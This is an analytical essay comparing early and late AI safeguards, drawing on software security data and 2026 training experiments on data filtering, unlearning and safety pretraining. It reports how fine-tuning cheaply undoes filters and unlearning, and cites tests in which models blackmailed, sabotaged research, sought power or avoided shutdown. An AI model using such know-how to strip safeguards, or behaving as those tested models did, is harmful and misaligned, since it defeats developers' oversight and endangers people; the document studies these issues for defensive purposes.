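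Part of the slowdown probably occurs because developers fix the easy flaws first. Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* says that older flaws tend to sit in code that teams hesitate to change, such as shared libraries and applications that bring in revenue. Some are in third-party components, which account for 66 percent of critical debt and whose flaws have a half-life of 358 days. A company may use a library that relies on a second library, and updating the second can break the first. An AI developer that builds on somebody else's model or tools could easily have the same problem.

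The 82 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an organization counts as having security debt if it has a single year-old flaw. If each flaw has a 42 percent chance of lasting a year, a company that starts with ten independent flaws is almost certain to qualify. The survival figures are more informative. They suggest a q between 10 percent, if "never" means five years, and 42 percent, if it means one year. That whole range is well above the 3.4 percent at which the two plans broke even in the cost model.

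There are good reasons not to put those percentages straight into the model. Veracode sells scanning and automated repair, so it benefits if readers think there is a crisis. Its customers aren't typical, and companies that pay for scans may well be more careful than others. On the other hand, Veracode discarded some bad data that would have made developers look better. When somebody scanned the wrong files and then the right ones, the system recorded thousands of "fixed" flaws that nobody had touched. The most extreme 0.01 percent of cases had accounted for more than a tenth of all closed findings.

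Open flaws are also only a proxy for safeguards that nobody built. About 80 percent of Veracode's findings have low or medium severity, and a team may be right to leave many of them alone. A company might take a safeguard against bomb-making more seriously than a minor coding fault. But a known flaw has a location in the code, so a scanner will keep finding it. No scanner will alert Furrow's company to a purchase limit that somebody promised two years ago and never built. So I expect forgetting to be a bigger problem for safeguards than for coding flaws, though I can't test this with the survey.

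People are especially likely to skip repairs when they gain nothing from them. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a programming contest in which teams wrote software, attacked one another's work and then repaired their own. On average, teams fixed only 34.5 percent of their bugs in the spring of 2015 and 45.3 percent that fall. The organizers suspect weak incentives, since teams far behind the leaders had little hope of winning and students who already had enough points to pass the course may have seen no reason to continue. A company that has already shipped its product and bears only part of the harm from its bugs has a similarly weak incentive to fix them.

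AI may change these rates, but the direction isn't yet clear. It helps developers write more code, which then has to be checked, but it can also write fixes. The Cyentia Institute (2026), which analyzed the data with Veracode, says the scans can't measure AI's role directly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* makes a good case that AI could help especially with old backlogs. One pass through a large program can find many problems, and the people who maintain it have the tests, the knowledge of the code and the authority to release a fix, though they still need to be given the time.

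### Microsoft's security push

In 2002, Microsoft paused other work to make time for security. The Code Red and Nimda worms had hit its products the year before, and in January its chairman, Bill Gates, told employees to put security first. According to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, more than 8,500 engineers put their projects on hold for two months to examine millions of lines of Windows code, which adds up to about 1,400 person-years of work.

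The effort cost more than $100 million in half a year. Most of that was the cost of the pause itself, Fisher (2002) reports in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*. Microsoft also delayed a family of server products, according to a timeline in the trade magazine eWeek. eWeek's *Building Up the Trust* reported that Microsoft officials later put the cost of the whole security initiative at more than $360 million, not counting a threefold increase in the security research budget.

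The early results were good. Microsoft issued 40 security bulletins that it rated critical or important in the first 320 days after the release of Windows 2000. For Windows Server 2003, which went through the push, it issued 9 in the first 320 days. Bulletins also fell for two older products after major updates. SQL Server 2000 had 13 in the 15 months before its update and 3 in the 15 months after, while Exchange 2000 had 7 in the 21 months before and 1 in the 21 months after.

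These are Microsoft's own counts, and other things besides the push changed between the two versions of Windows. The figures for SQL Server and Exchange are better because they compare each product with itself, but outsiders may have found the easiest flaws before the updates. In a later eWeek comparison, Windows 2000 had 62 bulletins and Windows Server 2003 had 24, a smaller improvement but still a large one.

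An editorial in USENIX's *Musings* (2020) says the push "didn't work", because people still had to install patches all the time. That is a demanding standard, and the editorial grants that the worms slowed down. The security researcher James Forshaw gives a more useful assessment in Microsoft's twenty-year retrospective. Forshaw writes that exploitable bugs are harder to find than they used to be, but there are more places to look for them. A retrofit can improve existing code without keeping up with the code the company adds later.

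We can't work out r from Microsoft's experience because nobody knows what the same protection would have cost in the original design. We can learn more from it about q. The work got done because two worms had made the danger obvious and the chairman had removed the competing projects. Few teams inside a company can bring about either condition themselves.

Microsoft then changed its routine to depend less on such orders. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain that each product team now got a security adviser during planning, the stage they consider the best opportunity to build secure software. An independent group reviewed the product two to six months before completion. Microsoft also kept the late push. It had come late by "historical accident", because the products were nearly finished when Microsoft decided to act, but Lipner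 and Howard concluded that a late review was good practice because it covers the finished version and can catch problems in old code that nobody has changed. A late check of a system that keeps changing shape likewise covers what the developer actually built.

### Android's new code

Google found a way to reduce memory-safety flaws in Android without stopping work or rewriting most of the old code. These flaws let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. For example, an attacker might use an oversized image file to overwrite the memory next to the space for the image. The languages C and C++ leave it mostly to programmers to prevent such errors. Rust, a newer language, blocks most of them automatically, so Google began using it for new parts of Android.

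Memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't shrink simply because other flaws became more common.

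New code could make such a difference while millions of old lines stayed in place because old code tends to have fewer flaws left, since people have had years to find and fix them. Suppose each year's new code brings 100 flaws and people find half of all the remaining ones every year. In the long run they find 100 a year. If new code stops adding flaws, they find 50 the next year, then 25, then about 12, without anyone rewriting the old code. Android's decline was slower than this because Google moved to Rust gradually. When it released Android 13, about 21 percent of new code in C, C++ and Rust was in Rust, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). By 2025, Google's own engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

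Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one, which it fixed before release. People have had longer to search the older code, so the true gap may be smaller, but it would have to shrink enormously to change the conclusion.

The safer language also seems to have saved work. Google undid medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review. Many engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although they may choose Rust for different kinds of tasks. If an early safeguard also prevents rework, it takes less work overall than the cost model assumes.

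Google kept its older protections. The one flaw in Rust code could have let a program write past the end of its memory, but the guard pages that Android's memory allocator places around such areas made it impossible to exploit. Rust also addresses only one family of flaws. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that the month's fixes included one for a critical flaw that let attackers run code remotely without any action by the user.

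Google made its change when Android was already more than ten years old, but early in the life of each new component. Furrow's company could similarly send every new tool through a permission check and leave the old tools for later. This would work less well if one of the old tools can place orders, because an attacker needs only one way around the check. Old tools also don't become safer with age unless somebody finds and fixes their flaws. Attackers can look for those flaws too, and Veracode warns that AI tools may help them find weaknesses that have gone unnoticed for years.

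## Training experiments on keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

AI researchers can use small models to come close to comparing safeguards built early with safeguards built late, a comparison the software records lack. They train several versions of a model with different safeguards, attack them all in the same way and see which safeguards still work. Much of this work concerns dangerous knowledge, especially in biology.

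A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, or try to remove it after training by editing the weights, which researchers call unlearning. A developer who filters has to decide before training what the model shouldn't know, while one who uses unlearning can wait until testers have found out what the model knows.

Unlearning tends not to last, though, when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of data). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps (adjustments of the weights). Methods designed to resist such attacks last for several hundred steps when outsiders test them, although their inventors often report thousands. This matters most for open-weight models,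 because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them.

### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning it takes to undo a safeguard in a model's weights. To measure it, researchers train a reference model on everything, including the unwanted subject. They then fine-tune the protected model on text about that subject until it matches the reference model, and count the text used, usually in tokens (words and pieces of words). Dividing that count by the count for a model protected only by filtering gives the safeguard's resistance relative to filtering. If the protected model needs 2 million tokens and the filtered one needs 100,000, the relative resistance is 20.

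These counts are upper limits, because a better attack might need less text. They also depend on how each experiment defines a successful attack. Matching the reference model at predicting medical articles is a different task from matching it on exam questions, so counts from different experiments usually can't be compared.

### Filtering whole documents

In the largest of these experiments on ordinary text, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They tested for that knowledge with harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous material, such as virology and genetic engineering.

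The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. Documents that contain at least two of the terms go to a classifier, a small model that estimates whether the text is about the unwanted subject. The rest, more than 90 percent of documents, pass without further checks. Building and running this filter took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards everything the word search flags, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

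With the strict filter, accuracy on one version of the biology test fell from 36 to 24 percent, about what a model would get by guessing. On an ordinary multiple-choice version, it fell only from 43 to 35 percent. The average score on general tests hardly changed, at 56.1 percent without the filter and 55.5 percent with it.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a late method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of an unwanted subject. Before any attack, the two did about equally well. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the late methods withstood. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. A company that regularly updates its model could therefore lose a late safeguard without anyone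 attacking it.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together. The researchers point out that when the text comes from a search tool, a person could read it without the model, so the model may add little.

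Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behavior. Earlier experiments that removed toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific knowledge from a small set of documents, but can be rude or go along with a harmful request without having seen any particular document.

### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. Only about 23 percent of their documents contained no medical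 tokens. In the documents that a document-level classifier would have discarded, about half of the tokens weren't medical.

The researchers tried two methods, masking and removal. In masking, the model still processes the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces those words. The largest model trained with removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. When the researchers asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

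The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned. It doesn't measure how hard it is to teach the model that knowledge later. In the fine-tuning test, undoing removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a widely used unlearning method that pushes a model's internal handling of a subject toward random noise. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, so most of removal's advantage came from filtering precisely. The unlearned model also showed by far the least knowledge before the attack, but recovered within a few steps. A developer that tested only the finished model, without fine-tuning it, could easily pick the weaker safeguard.

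Rathi and Radford also varied when filtering began, in models of up to 521 million weights. Filtering was about ten times less effective when they left the first 40 percent of training unfiltered. A developer who filters only the later stages therefore loses most of the benefit.

Early filtering can also make a later safeguard work better. After the same training in refusing medical questions, models trained on data with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as ordinary models did, without refusing other questions notably more often. Models trained on data filtered by document did worse, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

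### Undoing a filter for $80

The strongest evidence against relying on filters comes from protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others, and the gap grew with model size.

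Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, the rented computing time cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) correctly says that users can't reactivate a capability that a model never learned, but they may be able to teach it to the model with little training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good text to be harder, and note that the data and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, though an attacker wouldn't need the questions. This obstacle mostly disappears for proteins, because the sequences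 are in public databases.

So a filter is much more useful when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere. The protein study didn't test unlearning, so it isn't evidence for waiting. It does suggest that filtering the training data isn't enough to justify publishing a model's weights. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to train them on dangerous tasks.

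### DETER and its timing test

A filter misses some documents, and a model can pick up parts of a subject from neighboring ones. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore add active suppression while the model is still in pretraining. They again use medicine as the unwanted subject, and their models have between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights. The method works like this:

1. A classifier ranks documents by how medical they are. The researchers remove the most medical ones until they have taken out 20 percent of the text.
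2. They set aside the most medical part of what they removed, equal to 5 percent of the original text.
3. The model trains normally on the filtered text. After every 50 steps, the training program takes one step in the opposite direction on the medical text, changing the weights so that the model predicts it worse.
4. The program keeps separate records of the two kinds of step, because it uses recent steps to decide the size and direction of the next one. When the two shared their records, the model looked much more ignorant of medicine, but nearly all of the extra ignorance vanished within the first few steps of an attack.

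The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This table gives the number of tokens needed, relative to filtering alone:

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
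| 521 million | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.00 | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

The last two columns come close to comparing early suppression with late. Both methods start from the same filtered text and use the same amount of medical text to suppress the subject, one during pretraining and the other after it. At the largest model size, early suppression was about 14 times as hard to undo. It also did less damage to biology, the nearest subject worth keeping. Some of the gap may come from the method instead of the timing, because the late method was RMU, which works differently from DETER's backward steps.

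At the largest model size, DETER was about twenty times as hard to undo as filtering, but it was still weak. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo DETER, which is 0.010 percent of the tokens used in pretraining, and 0.10 million to undo filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi then tested when suppression should begin, following the design of a timing study by Sam and colleagues on teaching models safe behavior. They started suppression at the beginning of pretraining, 20 percent of the way through, or 60 percent through. They spaced the backward steps more closely in the later starts so that the total number stayed the same. They measured damage to biology as the increase in the model's error on biology exam answers.

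| Weights in the model | Start of suppression | Resistance relative to filtering | Damage to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 3.05 | 1.01 |
| 113 million | 20% | 3.01 | 0.90 |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.67 | 1.18 |
| 224 million | 0% | 4.07 | 0.73 |
| 224 million | 20% | 6.11 | 0.72 |
| 224 million | 60% | 6.78 | 0.96 |
| 521 million | 0% | 13.53 | 0.70 |
| 521 million | 60% | 16.01 | 1.02 |

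Starting at 60 percent gave the most resistance at every size. But at 521 million weights, starting at the beginning gave about 85 percent as much resistance and did noticeably less damage to the model's performance on biology. Using the late start's closer spacing from the beginning didn't reproduce its advantage, so the spacing doesn't explain it.

The researchers suggest that early in pretraining, a model may not yet handle medicine separately from other subjects. A backward step on a medical article could then damage features that the model also needs for biology or ordinary prose. Later, when the subjects have separated, suppression can target medicine more precisely. Larger models may reach this point sooner, which would explain why starting suppression early harms them less. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet looked inside these models to check it.

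Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early suppression becomes more attractive as models grow. Their biology results support this, since the advantage of starting early rises from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32. Their resistance results show no clear trend with size. An early start kept 83 percent of the late start's resistance in the smallest model, 60 percent in the middle one and 85 percent in the largest.

The best time therefore depends on the safeguard. Filtering should begin at the start, because the model learns from whatever it reads, while suppression can wait until the model has developed something to suppress. But even the late start in this test came well before the end of pretraining, so the result gives little support for waiting until the model is finished. It is more useful to a developer who discovers a risk halfway through a run. In the smallest model, suppression added some resistance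 even without a filter, though it worked much better with one.

### The price of a wrong filter

Casper and colleagues warn that a company that filters early may discover only at the end of a long training run that it filtered the wrong things, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. They cite gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a case where filtering proved ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several reasons why filters make mistakes, including the many languages on the internet and the way a text can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. Furrow's company would face the second problem immediately, because a filter against explosives could easily remove good advice about nitrogen fertilizer.

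The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took 0.83 percent as much computing as training. A company that added the same filter afterwards would have to repeat the training as well, which comes to about 120 times the original cost of the filter. In the cost model, that makes the retrofit multiplier r about 120, far above anything that the records of 171 software projects showed for ordinary repairs. (This counts only computing. Staff time would make the ratio smaller.)

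Having to retrain a model to fix a faulty filter is a weaker argument for waiting than it seems, because a company that never filtered would also have to retrain to add one. The company that filtered early has lost the 0.83 percent of extra compute and some useful text, and may have wrongly believed for a while that it was safe. Either company can also wait and use a better filter when it trains its next model, which adds only the usual filtering compute, unless it has already released the faulty model's weights.

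The two kinds of mistake also differ in how expensive they are to fix. If the filter let dangerous text through, the company has to retrain the model or fall back on unlearning. If it removed too much, the company can train the missing text back in. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. That seems optimistic given the protein study, because if the company can restore the missing knowledge at little expense, an attacker may be able to as well.

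Waiting also gives a company access to better methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a new component to existing unlearning methods and compares models that unlearned about the same amount of knowledge. After the same attack, models with the new component recovered less of that knowledge on both datasets. Such progress raises the option value of waiting, but it would have to continue for some time to close a gap like the one in DETER's largest model.

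*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which adds small modules to a model and trains each one mainly on a single sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. The developer can later switch off any module, or delete it before publishing the weights. One training run produced five versions of the model with a fifth of the computing that five filtered models would need. Switching off modules removed the subjects about as well as filtering did.

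The modules also worked better than filtering when the labeling was poor. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training data, the filtered models were about as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training. Models with their modules switched off were about as good as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through. The researchers think that once a module has specialized in a subject, it also absorbs much of the unlabeled text about it.

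This resembles the preparation plan in the cost model, since the company does some work early and decides later what to remove. But the company still has to choose the subjects before training starts. If Furrow's company built modules for explosives and poisons and then discovered a problem with hacking, it would have to use unlearning for the hacking knowledge.

### From small models to large ones

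Three of these experiments found that filtering leaves a wider gap in knowledge as models grow: those of Rathi and Radford (up to 1.8 billion weights), Maiwald and colleagues (3 billion) and Roland and colleagues (5 billion). That is encouraging, but the leading companies' models are much larger. Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few that someone shows it later.

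It is less clear that filters also get harder to undo as models grow. They did in the protein models, but in DETER's experiments the number of tokens needed to undo plain document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million in the smallest model to 0.10 million in the largest. The number needed to undo DETER rose fivefold over the same range, so its advantage over filtering would have grown even without that small decline. Still, Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and they don't claim that the trend holds for larger models or truly hazardous subjects.

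Medicine is a convenient substitute for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn some of it and researchers can test for it safely. But medicine is a huge subject with a recognizable vocabulary, while the knowledge needed for one particular weapon may be spread over a few papers that look like ordinary chemistry. Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked better for removing whole areas of science than for niche topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

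The measurements are also proxies. They show how well a model predicts text or answers exam questions, and nobody has worked out how much a given drop in those scores reduces the chance that someone builds a weapon. Most of the models never went through full post-training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that stage would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules.

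## Training experiments on when to teach a model safe behaviour

Filters and DETER-style suppression limit what a model knows. Developers also have to teach it how to behave, including refusing dangerous requests, telling the truth and not stealing money. Most do this in post-training. In 2026 several groups tested whether developers should start earlier, and their findings seem to conflict.

People confuse three claims about when to teach a model safe behaviour: that the behaviour lasts if a developer teaches it early, that teaching it late is good enough, and that later training can erase it either way. There is decent evidence for each claim, and which one matters to a developer depends mostly on what happens to the model after it learns the behaviour.

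### Starting at once or a little later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added safety material. To make this material, they used another language model to rewrite harmful web pages, keeping the useful facts and explaining why the conduct was dangerous. They turned the worst pages into short conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, they also scattered a marker meaning "possibly unsafe" through harmful pages, at about one position in twenty.

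The experiments started teaching safe behaviour at the beginning of pretraining, 20 percent of the way through, 60 percent of the way through, or never. Each model read only safe text until this teaching began, so a model that never received it is much like one whose developer filtered out everything harmful.

The best time to start teaching safe behaviour depended on how the finished model generates text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary sampling draws from the ten most likely tokens at each step. SafeBeam instead develops ten possible continuations side by side. It checks how likely each one is to produce the "possibly unsafe" marker next, drops the riskier half and continues with the rest.

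Under ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after they had learned to follow instructions. Straight after pretraining, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognize harm. Under SafeBeam, the model that started at the beginning did best.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on harmless grade-school math problems, which showed the clearest differences between starting points. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was again safest. With ordinary sampling, the researchers favor a start at about 20 percent in the paper's text, but in the chart caption they group a start at the beginning with it. Either way, the 60 percent start was no longer among the best, as it had been before the math problems.

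Under SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best except against attacks that use a computer search to find strings of text that trick a particular model. Models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted these attacks much better than models that started immediately. Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted them.

Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam works best when the model has had all of pretraining to learn what the marker means. They have some evidence for this, since a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could separate safe from unsafe text most cleanly in models that had seen the marker from the start. For ordinary sampling, they suspect that a model needs a general grasp of language before it can properly absorb safety lessons, and that earlier lessons produce only shallow habits. This explanation resembles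 the one for DETER's results, and neither has been tested.

A company that runs its own model controls the sampling program and can use SafeBeam, so these results give it a reason to start teaching safe behaviour at once. A company that publishes its weights can't make anyone use SafeBeam, so it should care more about the results for ordinary sampling.

An early start didn't make the models less capable. These are their scores, in percent:

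| Start of safety material | Average of seven tests | Grade-school math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Never | 36.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

Trivia alone accounts for more than half of the gap in the average between the models that started at 0 percent and those that started at 60 percent. The researchers credit the quality of the rewritten pages, but those pages may also contain facts that the safe text lacks. The models that started at 0 or 20 percent were slightly more willing to help with harmless requests under ordinary sampling, so the safety material hadn't made them refuse everything.

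The experiment's main weakness is that models that start earlier also see more safety material. If the mix stays the same, a model that starts 60 percent of the way through training sees only two-fifths as much as one that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most safety material weren't consistently the safest. That rules out "more is always better", but some intermediate amount could still be best. Giving models that start late a denser mix, much as DETER's timing test did with its suppression steps, would test timing more fairly.

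### A small dose at the end

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would lie, grab power or avoid shutdown when doing so would help it reach a goal, even though nobody had asked it for anything harmful. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to act partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes it behaving badly.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they added invented news stories, research papers and film summaries in which an AI faces a temptation and does the right thing. These documents made up about 1 percent of the text. They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor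 loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

The share of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 percent on the questions that the documents covered. It also fell from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 textbook questions that the researchers had written no documents about, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. Filtering out text about AI helped less, leaving the share at 31 percent on the covered questions.

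All the models then went through the same post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the untreated model still made the bad choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the extra documents.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents late. One model read them only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of its training. Another read them only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the very end, half of which were documents. The paper calls this the last 1 percent of training, although by token count it is closer to 0.2 percent. The table gives the percentage of bad choices on the covered questions:

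| When the model read the documents | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the "harmless" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Last tenth only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Last hundredth only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

The dose in the last hundredth gave about 91 percent of the full improvement after post-training, and nearly all of it with the instruction. The dose in the last tenth gave only about half of the improvement without the instruction and 81 percent with it.

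Before post-training, models looked better the later they were trained on the documents, but after post-training, the model trained on them throughout did at least as well as the others. A team that tested only before post-training would have chosen the model trained on the documents in the last hundredth of training, which was well ahead at that point. Results from Rathi and Radford's unlearned models were misleading in the same way.

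The two late doses contained the same 500 million tokens of documents, but these made up 1 percent of one training stage and half of the other. The dose in the last hundredth may have worked better because its documents were more concentrated, not because they came later. Both late models were trained on only about a tenth as many of these documents as the model that got them throughout, which makes their results more impressive.

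Timing also mattered for documents about badly behaved AI. A model that read them throughout made fewer bad choices after post-training than the untreated model (27 percent against 35), while one that read them only near the end made more (about 45 percent). Nobody has explained why, though Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target.

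A late dose is also cheap. A full training run cost about $35,000, and the researchers paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of documents. If computing costs rise in proportion to tokens, the final stage, its documents and a second round of post-training come to roughly $600, while including the documents throughout costs about $3,100. In the cost model, that makes the retrofit multiplier r about 0.2, compared with about 120 for the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The late doses also did less damage, lowering the average score on seven ability tests from 49 to 47 percent, while documents throughout lowered it to 45. For this safeguard, a company that is sure to do the work later has good reasons to wait. (A company with months of post-training to repeat would pay much more, and it needs to have kept a copy of the model from before post-training.)

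A developer can start even later than that. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4, a finished Anthropic model, would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On average, it did so 22 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned it on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The rate fell to about 1 percent, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in these conversations. The result depended on the quality of the examples. When the researchers skipped the last step in preparing them, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate fell only to 19 percent.

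In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report similar success at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. They used it to train models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial behavior, and the models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. The improvements also persisted under adversarial pressure.

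The comparison models in *Alignment Pretraining* also give some support to late teaching. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 made the bad choice 15 percent of the time without being trained on any of the special documents, about the same as the model trained on them in the last hundredth. Olmo 3 had a more complete post-training, so thorough post-training may achieve much of what the documents did. The comparison is loose, though, because Olmo 3 is also a more capable model overall.

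### How a few examples can undo the lesson

The evidence that later training can erase these lessons comes mainly from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could either follow a charter of fairness rules that favors crews who have had less work, or always hire the cheapest crew.

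Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter.
2. They taught it to follow instructions in general.
3. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew that the charter favored was also the cheapest, so that the examples fit both motives.
4. They tested it on assignments in which the charter and the price pointed to different crews.

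The model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a version that had read unrelated documents, so the midtraining had largely determined which motive the model took from ambiguous examples. Developers would hope for this result because real training examples often fit more than one motive. An assistant that gives honest answers may be honest, or may have learned that people reward answers that sound honest.

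The researchers then repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) so that the clerk hired the cheapest crew against the charter. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90 percent to 13 percent. Using five times as many midtraining documents raised that share only to 17 percent.

The lesson was less fragile than the figure of 2 percent suggests. The other 98 percent of the examples fit both motives, so the model couldn't learn from them which one to follow. Every example that distinguished between the motives favored the cheapest crew. It is fairer to say that 164 clear demonstrations outweighed a large library of descriptions. This is still a problem for developers, because nobody can read millions of training examples closely enough to be sure that 164 of them don't reward the wrong thing.

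Midtraining also had a more lasting effect in the reverse experiment. When the researchers midtrained the model to prefer the cheapest crew and then changed 164 examples to favor the charter, it still hired the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. The version with unrelated documents fell to 9 percent after the same change. So midtraining protected the profit motive considerably but the charter very little. This may be partly because hiring the cheapest crew is a simpler rule than the charter's long list of tie-breaks.

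The models trained with and without the 164 altered examples differed only in how they handled actual assignments. They knew the charter about equally well, and both said they preferred following rules to making money. A company that checks a safeguard by asking the model about its values could easily miss a failure like this one.

Developers also hope that midtraining will cover situations they can't demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the charter but involved only five of its seven deciding clauses. In cases that depended on the other two clauses, the midtrained GLM model followed the charter 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the version without charter documents. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, improved only from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank further when the researchers removed worked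 examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second setting, with an invented programming language, the models followed undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

The effect also weakened when the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding another Gemma model for correct answers to the ambiguous assignments instead of showing it examples to imitate. Without written reasoning, the model that had read about the charter ended up only 8 percentage points more likely to follow it than one that hadn't, and both usually hired the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still hired the cheapest crew.

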